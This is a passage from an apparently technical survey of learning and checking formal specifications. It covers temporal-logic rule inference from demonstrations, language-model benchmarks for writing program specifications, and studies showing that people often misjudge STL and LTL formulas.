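The labels the method keeps include the true one with probability at least 1 − α. When it can't rule out either label, it keeps both, so a weak formula gives uninformative answers instead of false confidence. The method could usually narrow the set to one label with α as low as 0.005 on the first task, but α had to be at least 0.01 on the second.

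This guarantee holds for new trajectories from the same source as the calibration data. It would not cover drives in fog if all the calibration drives took place in clear weather. It also applies to the labels, not the formula, so a rule that omits block B can still have a 99 percent guarantee.

Roy and Huang tested how often wrong formulas can pass random tests. They took formulas from a less thorough version of their learner, which compares its candidate formula with only three alternatives per round, and tested each on randomly generated traces. If a formula passes 60 such tests, one can be 95 percent confident that it misclassifies at most about 5 percent of traces from the same source. On arbitrary traces, 60 tests exposed all 44 wrong formulas. In the simulated environments, 60 tests exposed only 3 of 135, and 300 tests exposed only 21. The wrong formulas that survived disagreed with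 the correct ones on at most 0.2 percent of random runs. The statistical bound was correct even though these formulas were wrong, because the situations in which they failed hardly ever arose by chance. A system that seeks out such situations would reach them much more often.

Even a formula that is correct in one environment may be wrong in another. In a simulated taxi task, the learner couldn't distinguish "eventually deliver the passenger" from "eventually pick up the passenger and then deliver them". The taxi in that environment can't deliver a passenger without first picking them up, so both formulas accept the same runs. Roy and Huang count either formula as a success, which is reasonable as long as the environment stays the same.

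Other guarantees are purely logical. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025), which concerns systems that behave partly at random, proves that any formula its algorithm returns agrees with the sample and stays within a size limit. The rule "always at least 1.2 meters" would pass an equivalent test on the four drives.

### Explaining a demonstrator's choices

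A learner that only sorts traces ignores the fact that demonstrators chose their actions. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, ask which rule best explains those choices. They compare how often the demonstrations satisfy a rule with how often random actions would. If every demonstration satisfies a rule that random actions would nearly always break, the demonstrators were probably trying to follow it.

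Suppose k of n demonstrations satisfy a rule. Let s be the fraction k/n, and let r be the probability that random actions satisfy the rule. The method scores the rule by

(s/r)ᵏ × ((1 − s)/(1 − r))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

and excludes rules that the demonstrators satisfy less often than random behavior would. The formula comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which means assuming as little as possible about the demonstrators beyond how often they succeed. If all the rules are equally likely at the start, the score is proportional to the probability of the rule given the demonstrations.

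The rule "anything goes" always scores 1, because random actions always satisfy it. If all five demonstrations satisfy a rule that random actions satisfy only one time in ten, that rule scores 100,000. This solves the problem that the most permissive rule fits every set of correct traces.

The method can also allow for the reckless drive. Suppose, for illustration, that a random driver would keep at least 3.6 meters away throughout 5 percent of drives, and at least 1.2 meters away throughout 40 percent. Three of the four recorded drives satisfy the stricter rule, which scores about 888, while all four satisfy the weaker one, which scores only 39. The learner would therefore keep the limit at 3.6 meters and treat the reckless drive as a lapse. But if random drivers satisfied the stricter rule 30 percent of the time, its score would fall to about 6 and the learner would choose the weaker rule.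 The choice depends on a model of random behavior, so an error in the world model can change the specification.

When the demonstrations satisfy several candidate rules, the method always chooses the strictest. The rule "do exactly what one of these demonstrations did" is stricter than any other rule that all of them satisfy, so the method would choose this absurd rule if the researchers had not left it off the list of candidates.

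Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested the method on a grid where a robot must reach a charging tile without touching lava. The robot already had this rule. From five demonstrations, the learner had to infer a second rule, that if the robot gets wet, it must visit a drying tile before it recharges. The learner chose from 930 candidate rules written in a temporal logic without STL's thresholds, and it found exactly the intended rule in about 95 seconds.

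They also show why one might prefer such a rule to a reward function. They used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward for reaching a charging tile while avoiding lava, and it worked on the original grid. When they removed one charging tile, the path with the highest reward led through the lava, because the reward for charging sooner outweighed the penalty. A rule that forbids lava excludes that path. The grid was tiny and the example was built to make the point, but people can join separately learned rules with "and" without deciding how to weight them.

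Later work made the inference faster and extended it to more complicated rules. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) reduced the running time from exponential to polynomial in the length of a demonstration. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte et al., 2021) searched a class of automata that is too large to list.

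### Inefficient demonstrators

Chou and colleagues treat the effort people put in as evidence. A person who takes a detour presumably has a reason, and that reason may be a rule. The "suboptimal" demonstrations in their title are inefficient ones. They assume that every demonstration obeys the rule, so their method would accept the reckless drive as proof that 1.2 meters is allowed.

The learner usually needs to be given what the demonstrator was trying to minimize, such as path length, though in some cases it can estimate this along with the rule. It also needs a limit on how inefficient the demonstrator might be. Suppose a robot's path is 120 meters long and is assumed to be at most 20 percent longer than the shortest path that obeys the true rule. Then no path that obeys the rule can be shorter than 100 meters. The learner proposes a formula and looks for the shortest path that satisfies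 it. If it finds one of 80 meters, the formula must be missing a requirement. The learner adds the 80-meter path to its data as a negative example and tries again.

This method gets around the shortage of negative examples by inferring which shortcuts the demonstrator must have had a reason to avoid, so nobody has to record a spilled drink or a car crash. Chou and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, it returns the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations, if one exists. They tried it on simulated tasks for a seven-joint robot arm and a four-rotor drone, and report that it outperformed earlier methods that use only positive examples.

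The rules the learner can recover still depend on the demonstrations it gets. In one example, the rule is to visit region 1 and then region 2. The first demonstration visits both, so the learner can exclude "visit either one", which would have allowed a shorter path. But region 1 lies on the way to region 2, so the same path would be the shortest even if the order didn't matter. The learner can't infer that the order matters until it gets a second demonstration, which starts elsewhere and goes out of its way to visit region 1 first.

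The assumption about effort can also fail. A driver who takes the coast road for the view looks the same to the learner as one who has to pass through a checkpoint there. Unless its measure of effort accounts for the view, the learner may conclude that every trip must go along the coast.

### Unreliable recordings

All of these methods assume that the recording is accurate. Fahim and colleagues instead developed a method for LTL that allows for a limited number of corrupted entries in each trace. They tested it by generating good and bad traces from a known formula, corrupting some entries and trying to recover the formula.

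Fahim and colleagues first tested an air conditioner. The true rule was that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. They corrupted the traces in four ways, and in three cases they recovered the rule "whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied". This reverses the original implication and leaves out the heat. An air conditioner that never turns on would satisfy it, even if the room were hot and occupied. They had also told the learner in advance that the formula had to mention the air conditioning and the occupancy.

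A second test used six common patterns. Some of the results were:

| True rule | Learned rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬x₀ | ¬x₀ | "Never" became "not at the first step" |
| F x₀ | x₀ | "Eventually" became "at the first step" |
| G(x₁ → G x₀) | G(x₁ → x₀) | x₀ no longer has to continue after x₁ |
| F x₁ → (x₀ U x₁) | x₀ U x₁ | x₁ now has to happen |

None of the ten formulas in the two tests is equivalent to the true one. Fahim and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and compare them with an existing method, which did worse overall. That comparison is fair, and the learned formulas often share some of the original structure. But a nearly correct formula is no use for verification. A verifier given "not at the first step" would prove that a system obeys it and report success, even if the system did the forbidden thing at the second step.

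The errors mostly follow from the preference for short formulas. The learner looks for the smallest formula that misclassifies no more than an allowed fraction of the traces, up to 25 percent in the air-conditioning test. Dropping a G or an F makes a formula smaller, so the learner can leave out an operator that few of the traces depend on.

### Chosen variables and known answers

In every experiment, the researchers decided beforehand what the rules could be about. Li and colleagues kept the coordinates of the blocks and discarded the camera images. The robot on the grid could sense four colors, each of which mattered to the task or to a plausible alternative. Chou and colleagues gave their learner the number of regions the rule involves. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* lists its small number of predefined basic facts among the limitations for future work to address.

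Choosing the variables is a large part of writing the specification. The driving example could only produce rules about the gap because only the gap was recorded. If the drivers were keeping their distance because of children near the road, no formula over gaps could express that reason. For a chatbot, it isn't clear what to record instead of a gap. Someone would have to decide which measurable features of a conversation bear on harm before using any of these methods.

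Most of the experiments also had a known answer. Roy and Huang began with a formula and checked whether they recovered it, as did Fahim and colleagues, and the robot on the grid had an intended rule too. This is a sensible test because it reveals errors that a low misclassification rate would hide. It isn't available for the tasks where people most need help, since nobody has a correct formula for something like careful driving. A researcher could still measure how well a learned formula predicts the labels that people give to recorded drives, but a high score can hide errors, as it did for the rule for placing two blocks, which was about 98 percent accurate.

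## Tests of language models that write specifications

Mining tools and methods that learn from demonstrations need recordings of good behavior, but a language model can start from a sentence describing what a person wants. Lahiri uses the term "intent formalization" for the task of translating that sentence into specifications a computer can check.

These specifications range in coverage from single tests, to contracts checked as a program runs, to full logical specifications that a verifier can check for all inputs. The most complete specifications are written in special-purpose languages, and a compiler can generate the program from them. For example, the system 3DGen used language models to translate the English standards for 20 network data formats into such a language, then compiled the results into verified programs that read those formats.

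Lahiri distinguishes intent formalization from autoformalization, which translates a complete text into logic. Requests to a coding assistant are usually incomplete, so someone also has to decide what the requests leave unspecified.

### Two readings of one request

Suppose a user asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the program could keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4], or drop every number that appears more than once and return [1, 3, 4]. Lahiri notes that a language model typically writes code that keeps one copy, which is wrong if the user wanted repeated numbers removed entirely.

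A single test is enough to show which reading the user meant. A postcondition can state it for every list. For the user who wants repeated numbers gone, Lahiri gives two conditions:

- Every number in the result appears exactly once in the input.
- Every number that appears exactly once in the input is in the result.

These conditions exclude [1, 2, 3, 4], because 2 appears twice in the input. But they are still too weak. They accept [1, 1, 3, 4], even though 1 appears only once in the input, because neither condition limits how often 1 appears in the result. A program could therefore add a duplicate and still pass. The conditions also accept [4, 3, 1], and the request doesn't settle whether order matters.

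### Scoring a specification with tests

Tests can be used to score a model's specification with only inputs and their correct outputs. The specification should accept the correct outputs and reject altered ones. Comparing it with a reference specification written by an expert is expensive, and the expert can make mistakes.

GPT-4's Dafny specification for the common elements of two lists, which expert reviewers had labeled "strong", shows how this works. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats. The corrected version also requires every common element to be in the result. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the two versions give:

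| Output | Fault | GPT-4's version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 3] | None | accepts | accepts |
| [2, 3, 5] | 5 is in neither list | rejects | rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | 2 appears twice | rejects | rejects |
| [2] | 3 is missing | accepts | rejects |
| [ ] | 2 and 3 are missing | accepts | rejects |

GPT-4's version accepts the correct output, so it is sound on this test, but it rejects only two of the four altered outputs. If the alterations had only added or repeated elements, it would have received a perfect score. Altered outputs can also be correct. Both versions accept [3, 2], which is a mistake only if the user cares about order. This is why Lahiri measures completeness as a fraction. In the full evaluation, this scoring exposed three specifications that people had mislabeled and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors.

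### Real bugs in Java programs

Endres, Fakhoury, Lahiri and colleagues published an early test in 2024. They had language models write postconditions from English descriptions, then tested the postconditions on Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects. The postconditions caught about one in eight of the bugs, including some that Daikon missed.

A language model can use a program's description, while Daikon can use only its runs. If a function should return the smallest value in a list, according to its comment, but returns the first, a model can write a postcondition that the code violates. Seven out of eight bugs still went undetected, but the models tested are now several generations old. Even then, GPT-4 scored substantially higher for soundness and completeness than GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama.

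### Specifications for competition problems

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on Verus-SpecBench, a set of 581 problems from the programming contest website Codeforces. An AI agent reads a problem in English and writes a precondition, which should accept exactly the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which should accept exactly the correct outputs. It writes them for Verus, a tool for verifying programs written in Rust. Each agent had 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem. It could try its draft on three sample tests, all showing behavior that the specification should accept.

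One of their simpler illustrations is the task of finding the first position of a number in a sorted list. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, counting from zero, the first 20 is at position 1. A postcondition that only requires a 20 at the reported position is too weak, because it also accepts position 3. A precondition that requires each number to be larger than the one before is too strict, because it rejects this valid list.

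Some of the hidden tests came from Codeforces's official tests, which supply valid inputs and correct outputs. The rest came from "hacks", inputs that contestants design to break other people's programs. The postcondition should reject the wrong output that a successful hack produces, and the precondition should reject any hack that is an invalid input. Many of the wrong outputs therefore came from real programs, which makes them more convincing than random alterations. The average problem had 158 examples to accept and 76 to reject, and a specification had to classify all of them correctly.

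| Model | Accepted everything it should | Also rejected everything it should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

GPT-5.3 Codex's score fell 19 percentage points when the test also counted examples that the specifications should reject, so many of its specifications were too weak. The last three models scored low partly because some of their files didn't compile. Newer models have since replaced the three leaders, so current scores are probably higher.

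A model that can solve a problem can't always write a correct specification for it. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that GPT-5.3 Codex had specified incorrectly, all of which had a single correct output for every input. The model solved 153 of them in Python. Part of the reason may be that a program only has to compute the answer, while a specification also has to state which inputs are valid.

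In another experiment, GPT-5.3 Codex judged 191 of its own specifications that had compiled but failed a test. It wrongly marked 49 of them, about a quarter, as correct.

### Scores that depend on the prover

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores on easier problems. The problems came from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks. Each model received a task's description and a correct program, and wrote a specification for Rocq, software that checks proofs.

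In one task, a program has to sort the elements at every third position of a list and leave the others alone. Given [5, 6, 3, 4, 8, 9, 2], it should return [2, 6, 3, 4, 8, 9, 5]. A specification needs three conditions: the other positions keep their values, the values at every third position are sorted from smallest to largest, and the output contains the same numbers as the input. Without the last condition, the specification would accept [0, 6, 3, 0, 8, 9, 0].

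To score a specification, Yang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro Preview try to prove, for each test, that the specification accepts the correct output. Each task had about 756 such tests, plus ten wrong outputs that the specification should reject.

| Author of the specifications | Valid Rocq | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 78.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5 | 67.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 59.8% | 14.6% |
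| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.5% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7.9% | 1.2% |

The best score is low, but so is the score for specifications written by people. Researchers with years of experience in theorem proving wrote and reviewed specifications for all 164 tasks, and Gemini could complete the proofs of acceptance for only 30.5 percent of them. Claude 4.5 Opus completed the proofs for 19.5 percent, and DeepSeek-V3.1 for none. A failed proof can mean that the specification is wrong or that the prover wasn't good enough, so the scores are closer to lower bounds than to estimates of how often the models were right.

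Checking the specifications against the wrong outputs did not change any model's score. Yang and colleagues suggest that specifications for simple programs are unlikely to be too weak. But their check may also have been too lenient. A model first judged whether the specification accepted a wrong output, and it attempted a proof only if it answered yes. GPT-5.3 Codex approved 49 faulty specifications, which is a reason to doubt such judgments. The check also used only ten wrong outputs per task.

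### Verified specifications that require very little

Many earlier studies counted a specification as a success if a verifier could prove that the program satisfies it. Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) show in *Spec-Harness* that this measure is misleading. They collected 14,936 Java method specifications that had passed a verifier. Six language models had written most of them, using 11 different prompts, and two older tools, Daikon and Houdini, had produced the rest. Of all the specifications, 22.7 percent had no postcondition. Another 5.6 percent came with a program that the model had changed, so the verifier had checked the wrong code.

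They then scored the specifications with tests, and only 35.6 percent accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs and also rejected at least three quarters of the altered ones. The verifier had accepted a model's flawed precondition and postcondition for a method that swaps upper and lower case and returns other characters unchanged. The postcondition required only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so it allowed "b" to become "Q". The precondition excluded symbols such as "+", which the method handles correctly.

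In *Path2Spec*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in an older tool that used GPT-3.5-turbo. Of 107 verified pairs of preconditions and postconditions, 37 were weaker than the ones people had written. One postcondition required only that the result lie between the smallest and largest integers that Java can represent, which is true of every integer result.

Houdini had the highest verification rate in the comparison by Misu and colleagues, 94 percent on the smaller of two benchmarks. Houdini starts with many candidate conditions and deletes those that the verifier refutes. The verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory ones accumulate. In about nine in ten of Houdini's verified specifications with a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input, so the specification passed vacuously. Daikon's specifications had a different fault. A typical one,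 for a method that returns the absolute value of a number, stated that if the input is one of three recorded values, the output is one of three recorded results. On the smaller benchmark, about 6 percent of Daikon's verified specifications met the three-quarters standard, compared with 64 percent for the best group of language-model prompts.

Test scores can also help a model improve its work. Misu and colleagues let coding agents see their scores on one set of tests while writing, then graded them on another. OpenAI's Codex went from producing adequate specifications on 60 percent of tasks to 75 percent on the smaller benchmark, and from 25 to 41 percent on a sample of the larger one. Anthropic's Claude Code improved from 52 to 62 percent on the smaller benchmark, but fewer of its specifications passed the verifier, perhaps because stronger postconditions are harder to prove.

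The scoring is approximate: it matched the consensus of two human raters on 67 of 100 specifications. A more basic limitation is that the models wrote these specifications from the code. Misu and colleagues renamed the methods so that a name like "search" couldn't reveal the purpose, and they ran the code to get the correct outputs. As with mining, an accurate specification would therefore include any bug in the code. Verus-SpecBench tests intent formalization better because its agents had only the English problem and a few examples.

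### The figure of 24.8 to 34.2 percent

In their survey, Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for safe AI agents. Their most prominent evidence is that only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of language models' translations into a planning language are correct. Both figures come from one benchmark, *Planetarium*, which first appeared in July 2024.

The planning language, PDDL, describes a starting situation and a goal, and a separate program called a planner searches for steps that lead from one to the other. Suppose the request is to put the red block on the blue one, and the model writes a goal with the blue block on the red one. The description is valid, but the planner will find a plan for the wrong task. *Planetarium* tests for such mistakes by checking whether the model's description is equivalent to a correct one. GPT-4o produced valid descriptions 94.4 percent of the time and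 correct ones 24.8 percent of the time. According to Dantas and colleagues, GPT-4o worked without examples or extra training, and the figure for the best model with additional training for the task is 34.2 percent.

The range therefore describes 2024 models on three standard planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks, and is weak evidence about current models. It also concerns descriptions of tasks, not rules about what an agent must not do. For temporal logic, Dantas and colleagues found that leading models write syntactically valid formulas more than 90 percent of the time, but found no study of open-ended tasks in which fewer than 10 percent of formulas had the wrong meaning.

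### Formalizing the same request in two languages

Test-based scoring needs correct outputs, which a user with a new request may not have. A simple alternative is to have a model write many specifications and take the most common one, but this fails if the model tends to repeat the same mistake. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a program must return the largest position where a list decreases, or −1 if it never does. Of 30 specifications sampled from the model Qwen3.6-Flash, five were correct, but eight shared an error that allowed −1 even when the list does decrease. Voting would choose the faulty specification, which would accept a program that returns −1 for the list [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], where the correct answer is 1.

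Dai and colleagues instead have the model write the specification in two languages and accept it only if a solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, proves the two versions equivalent. They build the languages separately for each task:

1. The model writes ten draft specifications in ordinary logic.
2. An algorithm cuts the drafts into fragments, and each fragment becomes a building block of a new language. It cuts every draft differently for the two languages. For the rule "if the list is empty, the result is −1", one language might have the blocks "if the list is empty, then ..." and "the result is −1". The other might have "if ... then ...", "the list is empty" and "the result is −1".
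3. The model writes ten specifications in each language.
4. The solver looks for a specification in one language that is equivalent to a specification in the other.

The model can't copy the structure of its answer from one language to the other, so it should be less likely to repeat a mistake. The method was tested on an extended version of HumanEval and on LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems, with GPT-5.4 mini and two settings of Qwen3.6-Flash. A specification counted as correct if it rejected no correct outputs, the solver confirmed that it accepted at least 80 percent of them, and it caught every buggy program.

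| | HumanEval tasks | LiveCodeBench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted specifications that were correct, by voting | 42–70% | 28–61% |
| Accepted specifications that were correct, with two languages | 52–81% | 50–69% |
| Tasks with any accepted specification, by voting | 73% | 49% |
| Tasks with any accepted specification, with two languages | 30% | 9% |

The method improves reliability by leaving most tasks unanswered. That tradeoff is sensible for verification, where a wrong specification can let a faulty program pass. But many of the accepted specifications were still wrong, up to half of them for GPT-5.4 mini on LiveCodeBench.

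Shared errors are a major reason. When the model wrote two incorrect specifications in ordinary logic for the same HumanEval task, the two were equivalent 25.2 percent of the time. Using one specification from each new language lowered the rate only to 21.9 percent. On LiveCodeBench, the rate fell from 10.1 to 5.7 percent. Both languages come from the same drafts, and in most cases where the method accepted a wrong specification, none of the drafts was right.

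Agreement between two versions is weaker evidence of correctness on harder requests, because the model is right less often. Suppose each version is correct 60 percent of the time, independently of the other, and two wrong versions are equivalent 22 percent of the time. Both versions are then correct in 36 percent of cases and wrong in the same way in about 3.5 percent, so about 9 percent of agreements are mistaken. If each version is correct only 20 percent of the time, about 78 percent of agreements are mistaken.

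The solver can't detect a misreading that both versions share. If a model takes "never delete anything without approval" to mean that one approval covers the whole session, it can write that rule correctly in both languages. The solver will prove the two versions equivalent, even though both would allow an AI to delete the family photographs after the user had approved only some other deletion.

Disagreement between specifications can reveal what a task description leaves unclear. One HumanEval task asks whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, occurs inside another word, but doesn't say what to do if the word to look for is empty. In that case, the answer was "yes" under 13 of 22 valid specifications in ordinary logic and "no" under two. In one of the new languages, the answer was "no" under eight of ten specifications, while in the other it was "yes" under all ten. Comparing the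 two new languages exposed the gap, which voting would have hidden. Dai and colleagues found this case by hand, so it isn't yet clear how often disagreement points to real ambiguity.

### Norms without an answer key

All of these coding benchmarks use problems that somebody has already made precise. A Codeforces problem states the permitted range of each input, and the website has a program that checks each answer. Lahiri points out that current results mostly concern self-contained functions, whereas real software has side effects and changing state, and most development alters existing code. AI agents work in these conditions.

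Rules for agents also rarely come with labeled examples to test a specification against. For "delete nothing without approval", the owner could label traces, but would first have to settle questions such as whether the approval in "approve, delete, delete" covers both deletions. For "never give harmful advice", two careful people could label the same reply differently, so a specification could pass one person's tests and fail the other's.

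The benchmarks also supply the terms that specifications use. Agarwal and colleagues fixed the data types for each problem's inputs and outputs, so the agents only had to write conditions on them. For a specification of an AI agent's behavior, someone must first define terms such as *delete* and *approve*.

Codeforces hacks could be worth adapting to rules about an agent's behavior. People could compete to find traces that a proposed rule accepts but its owner would reject, and each one found would become a new test. The rule's owner would have to judge every attempt, whereas Codeforces can check hacks automatically.

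## Studies of people checking specifications

Someone has to decide whether to accept a specification, whatever its source. Programmers choose which of Daikon's conditions to keep, and the owner of a file-deleting agent has to approve the formula that a language model proposes. Papers on learned specifications often call their formulas "interpretable", which suggests that this step is easy. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims about temporal logic. Three of them cited social-science research in support, and none of the 25 had tested whether people other than the authors could interpret the formulas.

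### Judging rules for a game

Siu and colleagues ran such a test with 62 adults, most from the general public and some from research groups in formal methods. Each participant saw the map of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and an STL specification for the blue team's movements. To win, blue had to reach the flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. A specification was valid only if every plan that satisfied it would win. Participants could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that some plan could satisfy it and still lose.

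Here is a made-up specification of this kind, with game steps as the unit of time:

G₀₋₁₀ (distance to red > 1) ∧ F₀₋₂₀ (at flag) ∧ F₂₀₋₃₀ (at home)

A careful player can satisfy the formula and win. But the formula doesn't cover red players after step 10, so a plan that runs into one at step 15 can satisfy it too. The right answer is that some plans that satisfy the formula lose, but anyone who found the winning plan and stopped looking would answer "valid".

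After a tutorial and some practice questions, each participant judged 30 cases and earned money for correct answers. They got 45 percent right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would score about 33 percent, but half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would score about 50 percent.

The specifications came in three formats: the raw formula, an English version with each condition on its own line, and a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't be the main difficulty. This suggests that having a language model explain each formula in English wouldn't solve the problem, because the reader would still have to think through all the behavior that the formula allows.

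People who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28) and their scores varied widely. The 13 most familiar participants were very confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues point out that experts in formal methods rarely practice this kind of checking, and suggest that experience in auditing or quality assurance might be more useful.

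### Approval bias

More often than not, participants judged valid specifications correctly and misjudged those that allowed blue to lose. Both effects were large, at 0.82 and 1.12 standard deviations. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for a single winning plan and approved the specification once they found one. They note that earlier experiments with Z, another specification language, found a similar bias.

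A specification that allows losing plans is too weak, and people tend not to notice weak specifications in ordinary use. If reviewers also tend to approve them, they are likely to go undetected.

### Drawing examples before answering

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would do better if they had to work through examples first. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications for a simpler game, in which one blue agent had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. Participants could answer only "valid" or "invalid", so guessing would give 50 percent.

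A control group only had to answer. Before answering "valid", the other participants had to draw three paths for the agent that satisfied the specification and won. Before answering "invalid", they had to draw one that satisfied it and lost. For some of these participants, software checked each path and rejected any that broke the specification.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered without drawing paths | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
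| Drew paths without feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than chance, but they didn't differ significantly from one another. With only about 15 people per group and a wide spread of scores, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of ten points. Even the best group was wrong a third of the time, so drawing paths isn't enough. These scores can't be compared directly with the earlier 45 percent, because that experiment had three possible answers.

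Without feedback, 34 percent of the paths people drew broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy. Some missed a time limit by one step, and others ignored whole parts of the formula. People who drew paths that satisfied the specification were more likely to judge it correctly if it was valid, but also more likely to judge it wrongly if it was invalid. People probably misjudged invalid specifications because a weak specification still allows many winning paths, and drawing three of them makes it look safe.

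One participant took a more promising approach, imagining a robot that wanted to get caught and asking whether the specification would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could help people think this way by showing them paths that barely satisfy the formula (robustness close to zero).

In this experiment, people were not significantly worse at judging invalid specifications than valid ones, so the approval bias did not reappear. That may be because they had only two answers to choose from, or because the formulas were longer, with 43 to 97 symbols instead of the first experiment's 17 to 49. Either way, the bias is less certain than the first experiment alone suggests.

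Both experiments used toy games because the researchers needed a goal exact enough to mark the answers against. Real goals, such as driving carefully, are vaguer, which probably makes checking harder. But professional reviewers would know the system well, have more than one session to study it and face serious consequences for mistakes. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often engineers would be wrong, but they do undermine the assumption that people can check a formula just because it is short and its symbols have clear meanings.

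### Common misreadings of LTL

Even someone who reads a formula correctly can fail to think of a bad behavior it allows, and many people misread the formula. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studies these misreadings. The work began after two of the researchers attended a robotics talk that introduced LTL with a mistake. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed it, though some of the audience knew LTL.

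They ran four rounds of questions over two years. Three rounds used students from an applied logic course, and one used 29 researchers who had worked with LTL before. The first round served mainly to find good questions. In the other three, the proportions of wrong answers were:

| Task | 57 students (2021) | 29 researchers (2021) | 11 students (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
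| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Reading formulas was easier than writing them, which is an argument for having a machine write the formula and a person check it. But the formulas were short, and even the researchers described about one in seven incorrectly.

One question asked for a formula saying that a red light comes on at exactly one step, which need not be the first. One researcher's answer, in the notation used here, was

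F(red ∧ X G ¬red)

In words, the light is on at some point and off at every later step. Readers can test themselves here by looking for a trace that satisfies the formula but breaks the English rule.

One such trace is "on, off, on, off", with the light off from then on. The operator F can be satisfied at the third step, and the formula doesn't restrict the steps before it. A correct version is ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red), which keeps the light off until the one time it comes on. The mistake comes from reading "eventually" as "the first time". Four researchers made an error of this type, as did 12 students in 2021 and three in 2022. With the same error, a rule meant to allow the file-deleting agent exactly one deletion, F(delete ∧ X G ¬delete), would allow a thousand deletions as long as they eventually stopped.

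Greenman and colleagues identified several other common misreadings:

- **Until.** Many people think that "p until q" holds even if q never happens. When putting formulas into English, half of the 2021 students and nine of the 11 students in 2022 showed signs of this belief. It would lead them to accept ¬delete U approve as the file-deletion rule, which needs the weaker operator W. Others believe that p has to stop when q begins.
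- **Missing "always".** The formula red → X X X red says something only about the first step. Many people read it as a rule for every time the light is on. Leaving out "always" was also the most common error in writing formulas.
- **Wrong step.** People often put the right condition at the wrong time, for example by applying the second half of an "if ... then" to the next step instead of the current one.

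Some errors came from operator names. One tool called the "next" operator *after*, and some students put it between two clauses, as in English. The tool accepted these formulas but gave them a different meaning from the one the students intended. The problem seemed to diminish when Greenman and colleagues renamed the operator *next_state*.

The participants answered questions about lights on a panel or parts of a locomotive, without software that could show them what a formula allows. Such software might catch many of these errors, but not all. If someone builds a system and writes its specification based on the same misunderstanding, the verifier will find no conflict between the two.

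### Recent work on readability

More recent projects try to make formulas easier to read or write, but few measure whether people catch faulty ones. Greenman and colleagues have put a free LTL tutor online. *Tempus fugit* (Bisping, Loch and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser game in which players cast spells whose conditions are temporal logic formulas. Players build a trace turn by turn, so winning involves learning to read the formulas. The game is an appealing way to introduce the subject, but the paper reports no test of what players learn.

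In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in a specification language rated specifications from 1 to 5 and considered the machine-written ones about as clear and accurate as the reference versions. These ratings measure how good a specification looks, and GPT-4's specification for the common elements of two lists had also looked good to expert reviewers. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) reports a more objective test, in which seven master's students had to fill in missing specifications so that small Dafny programs would pass verification. They succeeded on 85.7 percent of the tasks with an AI tool. The programs included tests that would pass only with correct specifications, so the students didn't have to judge whether a specification was right.

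### Sorting mined conditions

Daikon's output poses a slightly different problem, because each condition is simple but there are many of them and some are wrong. Staats, Hong and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding User Understanding*, gave 30 students in South Korea a printed Java program (a stack, a matrix or a polynomial) with 84 to 127 conditions that Daikon had inferred from 1,000 random tests. The students first studied their program and wrote five conditions of their own, then marked each of Daikon's as correct or incorrect.

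The students only had to decide whether each condition matched what the code does. Staats and colleagues told them to assume that the program was right, so they didn't have to guess what the programmer wanted. Even so, they wrongly rejected an average of 9 to 32 percent of the correct conditions, depending on the program and the group. They wrongly accepted 26 to 59 percent of the incorrect ones.

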